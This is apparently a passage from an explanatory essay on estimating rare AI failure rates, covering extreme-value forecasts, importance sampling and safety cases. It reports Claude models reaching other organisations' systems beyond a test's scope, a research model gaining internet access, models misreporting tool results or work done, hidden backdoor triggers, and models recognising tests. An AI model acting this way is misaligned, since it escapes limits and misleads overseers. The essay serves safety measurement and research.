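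Some incidents from 2026 illustrate how much a failure rate depends on the situations it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

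Claude Mythos 5 did much worse in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Anthropic's search did not cover. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and definition of an incident differed. But most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations quite unlike AISI's test, so their average would not have helped predict what happened there.

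Counting failures was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic had overlooked.

### Errors close to most inputs

In one idealised case, a network with a very small average error still failed on some inputs. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on ten million random points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on either sphere was at most about 3 in 10 million. Yet the researchers found errors by moving points step by step along the spheres in the direction that made the network less accurate.

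They also proved that errors on a high-dimensional sphere must lie close to most other points. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, a random point is typically only about 1/√d from the equator, whichever point one chooses as the north pole. Suppose the network gets a share μ of the sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from everything else if they form a single round cap at a pole. The cap starts about z/√d above the equator, where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. A typical point is near the equator, so its distance from the nearest error is also about z/√d, or less if the errors have any other shape.

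| Share of the sphere in error | z | Typical distance to the nearest error, at most (d = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 0.27 |

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so all these distances are small. Reducing the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in a billion makes errors on random points 100,000 times rarer, but it moves the nearest error only about 60% farther away. The improvement therefore protects much less against someone who can make small changes to an input than it does against random inputs.

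The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which is untrue of photographs and even less true of text. Text consists of separate tokens, so a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The theorem also doesn't give an attacker a way to find the nearby error, and that error may be harmless. It doesn't apply to a network with no errors at all, though random tests could never confirm that a network had none.

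### Triggers that no feasible test reveals

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can hide failures from every feasible test. Their method uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that a software update came from the manufacturer. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature.

The trainer starts with an ordinary network and adds a component that checks each input for a valid signature, which could be in the last digits of an image's pixel values. The network gives its normal answer unless it finds a signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the trainer wants. With the secret key, the trainer can sign any image with changes too small for anyone to notice.

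A tester who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the honestly trained version. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of carrying a valid signature, finding one at a billion tests a day would take about 10²⁷ years. The difference between the two networks' average errors is too small to measure.

This theorem shows what a saboteur can do, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such triggers. It also depends on the security of digital signatures, which cryptographers generally accept but have not proved. A tester who can inspect the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed triggers that stay hidden even from someone who reads every weight, but only for certain simple networks with random features. A user can sometimes disable a trigger without finding it, for example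 by rounding off the last digits of every pixel, which would destroy a signature stored there.

The theorem implies that no amount of testing from the outside can show that an arbitrary network has no hidden failures. A safety case therefore needs further evidence, for example about who trained the network and on what data.

### Arguments that need only an average

Many safety arguments don't need a limit on every query, because an average is the right quantity for frequent, small failures. Suppose a shop's chatbot can grant refunds of up to $50, handles a million requests a day, and wrongly pays out on one in 10,000. The shop loses at most $5,000 a day, whether the errors are spread out like Model A's or concentrated like Model B's. If fraudsters find a query that always works, the failure rate will rise, so the shop needs the average for its actual customers. It can monitor that average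 and step in when it changes.

The argument works because one failure can cost at most $50. Without such a cap, rare failures can account for most of the expected harm. A failure that happens once in a billion queries and costs $10 billion adds $10 to the expected cost of every query, and 10,000 tests would almost certainly not include one.

A model's limited abilities can also limit the harm it does. If a model can't plan and carry out a catastrophe, it doesn't matter how strangely it behaves on its worst query. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, relies partly on this kind of argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities.

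The report calls undiscovered severe misalignment that is pervasive "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and tests of the current models. For undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low. This is a claim about an average, and a sensible one, since broad testing is much better at finding pervasive problems than context-dependent ones. The report also acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

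METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

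The review supports capability arguments, because METR accepted that the risk was low without any bound on the models' rarest behaviour. But an argument from limited ability holds only while the models' ability stays limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Forecasts of average ability help only partly, because a cap on harm depends on narrow skills such as writing exploits, and the general trend gave little warning of Claude Mythos Preview's lead in that skill.

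OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

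Several of OpenAI's measures limit the damage from a failure, whatever its probability. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Littlewood and Strigini had recommended the same approach for other software, which was to design the system around it so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate systems. A developer can check a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 30,000 tests without a failure, while checking the rate needed for the chatbot at the start of this section would have taken about ten trillion.

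The separate layers must still fail more or less independently, which is harder to arrange for an AI model than for a reactor because a model may look for gaps in its containment. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now has its strongest models test the containment continually, which should reveal the weaknesses those models are able and willing to find, though a more capable model may find others.

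## Can rare failures be forecast from milder ones already seen?

Ten thousand tests without a catastrophic answer may still include near misses, such as a harmful request that the model refused but had a 1% chance of answering. Engineers who design sea walls also learn from near misses. They may have a century of records and need to know the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, so they extrapolate from how the highest recorded floods are spaced. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

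### Laws for the largest value

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent quantities approximately follows a bell curve, for almost any distribution of the individual quantities. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Suppose the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution is shifted and rescaled as n grows. If its distribution settles to a fixed shape, that shape must be Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse-Weibull.

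The Gumbel form arises when the tail falls off roughly exponentially. Suppose each draw exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. The chance that all n draws stay below ln n + x is then (1 − e⁻ˣ/n)ⁿ, which approaches the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e⁻ˣ), as n grows. Heavier tails, which fall only as a power of x, lead to the Fréchet form. Tails that end at an upper limit usually lead to the reverse-Weibull form. This is the mirror image of Weibull's formula for chains, which describes a minimum, the strength of the weakest link, with a lower limit of zero.

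The three forms give very different forecasts. The table shows the level that one draw in n exceeds, for a simple example of each.

| Distribution of one draw | Form of the maximum | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with mean 1 | Gumbel | 6.9 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Exceeds x with probability x⁻³ | Fréchet | 10 | 46 | 215 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Reverse-Weibull | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999999 |

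Molecular speeds in a gas belong to the Gumbel group, so the top speed in a thousand litres of air is only about 6% higher than in one litre. Physicists know this from the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. A forecaster studying a language model has to assume one of the forms or infer it from the worst results seen so far.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to language models. A single answer either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so if all 1,000 answers in a test are safe, the results are identical and there is nothing to extrapolate. They therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour when given that query. This probability varies from query to query even when every answer in the test was safe.

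They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in ten billion has a score of −3.1, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.4. The score has no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend a trend in ψ indefinitely without predicting a probability above 100%.

If the highest scores follow the Gumbel form, the share S of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, with a negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

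ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the worst score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit the line only to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose one test query in 100 scores above −1.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.2. The line then rises by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in rarity.

| One query in | Score ψ | −ln p | Elicitation probability p |
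|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.9 | 2.5 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.6 | 1.8 | 16% |

Each step multiplies −ln p by 0.74, so −ln p follows a power law in the number of queries, with an exponent of about −0.13. This is a scaling law for the worst query instead of the average one. The researchers expect it partly by analogy with training, where loss falls as a power law as developers put in more optimisation. Taking the worst of more queries is also a kind of optimisation.

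The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the one-in-1,000 score were −1.3 instead of −1.2, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 8.5%, and if it were −1.1, the forecast would be 26%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely four Claude models were to reply to each query with one particular harmful sentence. Each calculation takes only one pass through the network, so they could find the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and compare it with a forecast made from 100 to 1,000.

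The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores, which extrapolates from average behaviour, were too low 72% of the time. On average, the line missed by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, and the bell curve by 2.4. Since most of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by factors of thousands. Many of the true probabilities were so tiny that even a miss that large had no practical importance.

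The two methods differed much more in accuracy when forecasting another quantity, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold that hardly any test query had crossed. With 1,000 test queries, the line was typically off by a factor of about 6 and the bell curve by a factor of about 11,000. The bell curve describes ordinary queries well, but a small error in its width causes an enormous error far out in the tail.

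Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query gets a single reply. This chance can be high even if no query is especially likely to get a harmful answer, because small chances add up over many queries.

A fixed sentence is only one of many ways to give harmful information. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries per topic and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This method takes at least a million answers per topic, so the main tests used fixed sentences.

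The researchers also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that prepare a model for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, their error was 14 points and the bell curve's was 18. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in open-ended work.

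None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion a day needs a forecast that covers a millionfold increase. In the worked example, the line gives 58% for the worst query in a billion, and the same small changes in one score change that to 33% or 76%. Such long forecasts are hard to check because that takes enough trials to observe the failures directly. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count, used for comparison, of 8 failures in 100,000 runs.

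### Why the forecasts are usually too high, and when they are too low

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of these forecasts into separate parts, one of which is an upward bias that occurs even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method fits the logarithm of a query's rank as a function of its score, then inverts the line to get a score from a rank. Chance scatter among the ten scores makes the inverted line too steep, and the effect grows the further the forecast extrapolates.

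In the worked example, suppose the true tail is exactly the line in the table. Forecasts for one query in 100,000, made from many different sets of 1,000 queries, would have an average score of about −0.33 instead of −0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 25% instead of 16%. This bias helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low, compared with about half for an unbiased method. Jones and colleagues also noticed that their overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

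For a safety case, it is better to be wrong in this direction. But a second part of the error comes from curvature in the tail and can go either way. The forecast is too high if the tail thins out faster than an exponential one, because the worst scores then rise more slowly than the line, and too low if the tail thins out more slowly. Even a bell curve's tail is too curved for the method at ordinary sample sizes, although its maximum approaches the Gumbel form as the sample size goes to infinity.

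The dangerous case is a type of failure absent from the test set. Suppose that one query in 30,000 belongs to an unusual type on which the model fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 97% chance of including no queries of this type. In 100,000 uses, the type appears about three times on average and has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. The forecast of 16% for the worst query would then apply only to the ordinary types, while the true figure is 90%.

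Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a simple correction to the forecast can't fix this. Two models can produce the same 1,000 test scores when only one of them has the hidden failure. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 90,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing this type of failure at least once, which is nearly as many as the forecast was supposed to cover.

To see what real tails look like, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest value among 50,000 conversations from samples of 5,000, for several quantities:

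- the length of the reply
- its toxicity, as rated by another program
- the chance that a small language model would begin a reply with an offensive word
- how surprising the reply was to that model, both per token and in total.

The tails varied greatly. In units where the method's built-in bias is 0.8, the average error ranged from −0.7 for total surprise to 2.5 for toxicity. The tails for length, toxicity and offensive words seemed to have an upper limit, like the reverse-Weibull example, so the straight line overshot. The error also depended on how many conversations the forecast started from. None of these quantities measures serious harm, and Schwarzer and Niekum think measures such as the economic cost of a failure may have heavier tails.

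### Training a model to have a predictable tail

The shape of the tail is a property of the model, so a developer can try to change it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to make the straight-line forecast more accurate. At each step, the training program randomly splits a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set. It fits the line to the worst results in the test set, compares the forecast with the worst results in the deployment set, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

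The first version often reduced the forecast error by making the model worse. The forecasts are usually too high, so raising the actual risk to match them is an easy way to reduce the error. The researchers therefore blocked any part of an update that would raise the risk on a task.

In one experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion weights had a one-word password in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. Most of the prompts that tried to extract the password were moderately difficult to resist, but about 0.3% were much stronger attacks that the researchers had found by automated search. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the stronger attacks, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three.

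On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and the chance of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks reduced that chance just as much, but it cut the squared error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour in unrelated conversations more than a hundred times as much.

In the other experiment, a small network had to find its way across an eight-by-eight grid. About one layout in 650 was full of traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training. A simple linear correction to the forecasts then raised these reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

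These results may not carry over to large models. In a trial with an 8-billion-weight model, the squared error fell only about 1.4-fold over three runs, partly because the forecasts for that model were already better. In both main experiments, the training pools also contained the rare type of failure. The method can therefore reduce a danger the developer already knows how to produce, but the experiments don't show that it works on one nobody has thought of.

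### What repeated attempts reveal

Extrapolation from the worst queries requires a probability for each query. Sometimes an average over many queries also reveals the shape of a tail.

In 2024, two groups gave language models many attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. One group used mathematics and coding problems. The other used harmful requests, where each attempt was a jailbreak that succeeded if the model complied. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts.

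Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law is odd. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The data confirmed this for each problem, so the power law must come from how difficulty varies between problems.

Two sets of problems can have the same average success rate on the first attempt but different chances that all k independent attempts fail. If every problem has a 50% success rate, that chance is 1/2^k, but if the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it averages 1/(k + 1).

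| Attempts | Unsolved, if every problem has a 50% rate | Unsolved, if rates are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 0.1% |

In the second set, the easy problems disappear quickly, and after 100 attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with success rates of a few per cent or less. More generally, suppose that the density of problems with a small success rate p is Cp^(b−1). For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), and the share of unsolved problems is

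∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = CΓ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given b. This is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies that the density near zero has this form. The smaller b is, the more nearly impossible problems there are.

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, is an exception that supports the explanation. Jailbreaks succeeded against it faster than any power law predicts. Every harmful request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average down.

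The researchers turned this into a forecasting method. They estimate each problem's success rate, fit a smooth distribution to the rates, and calculate the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average curve. But a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts might have a success rate of one in a million or exactly zero. The method uses only the number of such problems and relies on the assumed distribution for their success rates. If some were impossible, the curve would eventually level off instead of following the power law.

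For jailbreaks, the exponent describes the requests that are hardest to get through, and so how long a model's strongest refusals last against repeated attempts. The method of Jones and colleagues instead uses the few queries that work most easily. These are at the opposite end of the distribution and have almost no effect on the curve once k is large.

### Forecast and observed failure rates

OpenAI has compared forecasts of unwanted behaviour with what its models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write another. A language model acting as a grader then counts how many of the new replies show each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real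 conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 and three later models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For the last of these models, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the outcomes. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
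|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which means using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting it as a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21.

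Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation was easier to achieve because the rates ranged from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000, and some kinds of behaviour are always more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

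The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates had changed. It was more accurate than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in disallowed content, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts gave the correct direction for seven. OpenAI had cautioned that error rates on those prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

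Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). It classified at least 98.9% of the traditional evaluations in each group as tests.

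The method measures an average over replies, so it works only for failures common enough to show up among those replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A safety case for a chatbot with a billion queries a day may have to deal with failures many millions of times rarer than that.

### When the queries change

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same source and leave changes in the source to later work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using 30% of its queries to reliably forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request appeared in both groups.

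Real use is less stable. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical unwanted behaviour varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, though some of that variation may come from updates OpenAI made after release. When the team repeated its simulation with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which an outside researcher could use, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For rarer behaviour, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

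If a news event or an online post suddenly makes a dangerous kind of query more common, the line was fitted to a mix of queries that no longer exists.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, refit the line as new queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would reveal a gradual drift towards more dangerous queries, but would give little warning of a new jailbreak that works on the first attempt.

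## Can methods from physics compute the probability of a rare failure directly?

A forecast from the highest scores in a test depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail. Chemists also study events too rare to wait for. A computer simulation of a protein may cover a millionth of a second, while the change of shape they want to see happens about once a second. They have therefore developed ways to make the rare event happen often in a simulation and then calculate how often it would happen naturally. Physicists can sometimes calculate a probability without a simulation, using the laws that govern the parts, as Boltzmann did for fast molecules. Researchers have begun to try both approaches on neural networks.

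### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often one distribution produces a rare event by sampling from another distribution in which the event is common. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives the answer x to a certain query, and let q(x) be the probability that a second model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The chance of a harmful answer is then

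P = Σ p(x) h(x)

= Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

= the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers drawn from the second model.

The sums run over all possible answers. The second line multiplies and divides by q(x), which is valid if the second model can produce every harmful answer that the first can. Language models suit this method because anyone who runs one can calculate the exact probability of any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

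Suppose the model under test gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the second model does so half the time, and that both produce the various harmful answers in the same proportions. Every harmful answer then has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the second model will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, typically to within 4% or 5%. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be as precise.

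The method works much less well if the two models tend to give different harmful answers. Suppose half of the first model's harmful answers are of a kind that the second model gives only once in 10,000 times. A sample of 500 answers from the second model then has a 95% chance of containing none of that kind, and the estimate is about half the true value. In most of the other cases, a single answer with a very large weight makes the estimate about ten times too high. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but a tester usually has only one estimate. Most of the work therefore goes into finding a good second distribution.

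### Tilting a model that writes stories

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took theirs from statistical mechanics. The researchers, physicists at the University of Nottingham, give each text x a score φ(x) and change its probability to

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ).

At λ = 0 this is the original model. A positive λ makes low scores more common, and a negative λ makes high scores more common. The exponential factor is the one in the Gibbs distribution, with the score in place of the energy. The constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one and equals the average of exp(−λφ(x)) over the model's ordinary texts.

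Nobody can simply ask the model for texts from this tilted distribution, because a model writes one token at a time and the score depends on the whole text. Path sampling, which chemists use to find rare routes from one molecular state to another, gets around the problem:

1. Start with a text the model has written.
2. Cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. If φ rises by Δ, accept the new text with probability exp(−λΔ), or always if that number is above 1. Otherwise keep the old text.
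4. Repeat many thousands of times.

In the long run, texts appear in proportion to p_λ(x). With λ = −0.5, a new ending that raises the score is always kept, and one that lowers it by 2 is kept 37% of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of the rule because the model wrote the new ending, so a tester needs only the model's outputs.

One value of λ covers only part of the range of scores. Dorman and colleagues therefore ran the procedure at ten strengths in each direction and combined the results by umbrella sampling, another method from molecular simulation. If run k used the tilt λₖ and supplied a share αₖ of all the samples, each text in the pool gets the weight

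w(x) = 1 / Σₖ [αₖ exp(−λₖφ(x)) / Z(λₖ)].

The constants Z(λₖ) are unknown at first, but each is an average that the weighted pool can estimate. This gives as many equations as unknowns, and a computer solves them together. The solution joins neighbouring runs where their scores overlap. Suppose a score of 10 is 100 times rarer than a score of 5 in the ordinary run, and a score of 15 is 1,000 times rarer than 10 in a tilted run, after correction. Then 15 is 100,000 times rarer than 5. This requires every pair of neighbouring runs to overlap, so the researchers checked that they did so by at least 3%.

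#### Results and cost

They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They scored difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. A score of 1 suits a child of five or six, and 14 suits a university student. They also studied the probability the model assigned to its own texts. Every text continued the same opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest, for 100 tokens.

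For each score, the researchers compared the tilted runs with 4.2 million ordinary texts, using about 400 million tokens for each method. The ordinary texts left much of the tail empty, but the tilted runs filled it in, reaching probability densities orders of magnitude lower and giving estimates with much smaller relative uncertainty. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates in the far tail by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues think they are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

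The runs also produce examples of the rare texts, whereas extrapolation gives only a probability. Some were harder to read than almost anything in the training data, yet the model assigned them quite high probabilities. Many of these repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a story about a friend called "Trurururu". A developer could therefore block such texts by counting repeated tokens, which takes little compute and can be done while the model is generating text.

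The full set of results, which covers one story opening, took about a billion tokens. Google reported in 2025 that it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about a billion every two seconds. At that rate, processing the tokens needed for a thousand openings would take about half an hour.

A greater difficulty for safety testing is that the score has to change gradually. If φ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other, the run accepts every new ending until it reaches a harmful text, so it finds one no sooner than ordinary sampling would. Dorman and colleagues suggest a graded substitute, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe content. With a poor substitute, the method is still correct in principle, but the runs may never reach the harmful texts. Under a strong tilt, a run also gets stuck once it has found an extreme text, because nearly every new ending is less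 extreme and is usually rejected.

### Asking 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to harmful answers. The researchers first measured how rare such answers are. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public test, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small safety-trained models. Each model answered every request once by always picking the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times by sampling tokens at random.

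| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can change which model looks safer. With few answers, the larger Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 answers it did so for more requests.

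Figures like those in the last column depend heavily on the program that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of that model's answers, though the rate could differ for a model that words its refusals differently.

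To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made a version of each model that gives harmful answers more readily but otherwise stays close to the original. They sampled from this version and reweighted its answers. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough for a probability of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts and flattery. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealised example, as one would expect if the altered model produces harmful answers in slightly different proportions from the original. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm a probability much below one in 10,000.

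They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another.

### Which prompts?

Importance sampling over answers gives the failure probability for each query, but the overall rate also depends on which queries people send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, from September 2026, addresses this with an artificial source of prompts. The method draws a short list of random numbers from a bell curve and converts it into a string of tokens, based on how another language model arranges its vocabulary. The prompts may not make sense, but their probabilities are exactly defined, and anyone can reproduce them. The researchers then searched for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, which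 waste computing power.

To reach rare failures, the researchers used subset simulation, a method engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. It raises the threshold in stages. The tester might keep the worst tenth of the prompts, generate more prompts like them, keep the worst tenth of those, and so on. If 40% of the prompts generated after three such stages cross the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 queries and needs only ordinary access to a model. The researchers tested it on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

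The estimates varied substantially when the vocabulary came from a different language model, and the researchers describe them as "controlled reference measures" rather than rates to expect in use. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a gas in equilibrium, because the distribution of its microstates is known from physics, whereas no theory gives the distribution of what people will ask.

### Working from the weights

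All these methods still have to run the model and find the failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would like to calculate a failure's probability from the weights instead. One reason, given in Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025), is that a failure too rare to show up in random tests can become common when circumstances change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC also points out that a highly intelligent system might recognise a test designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and behave well for that reason.

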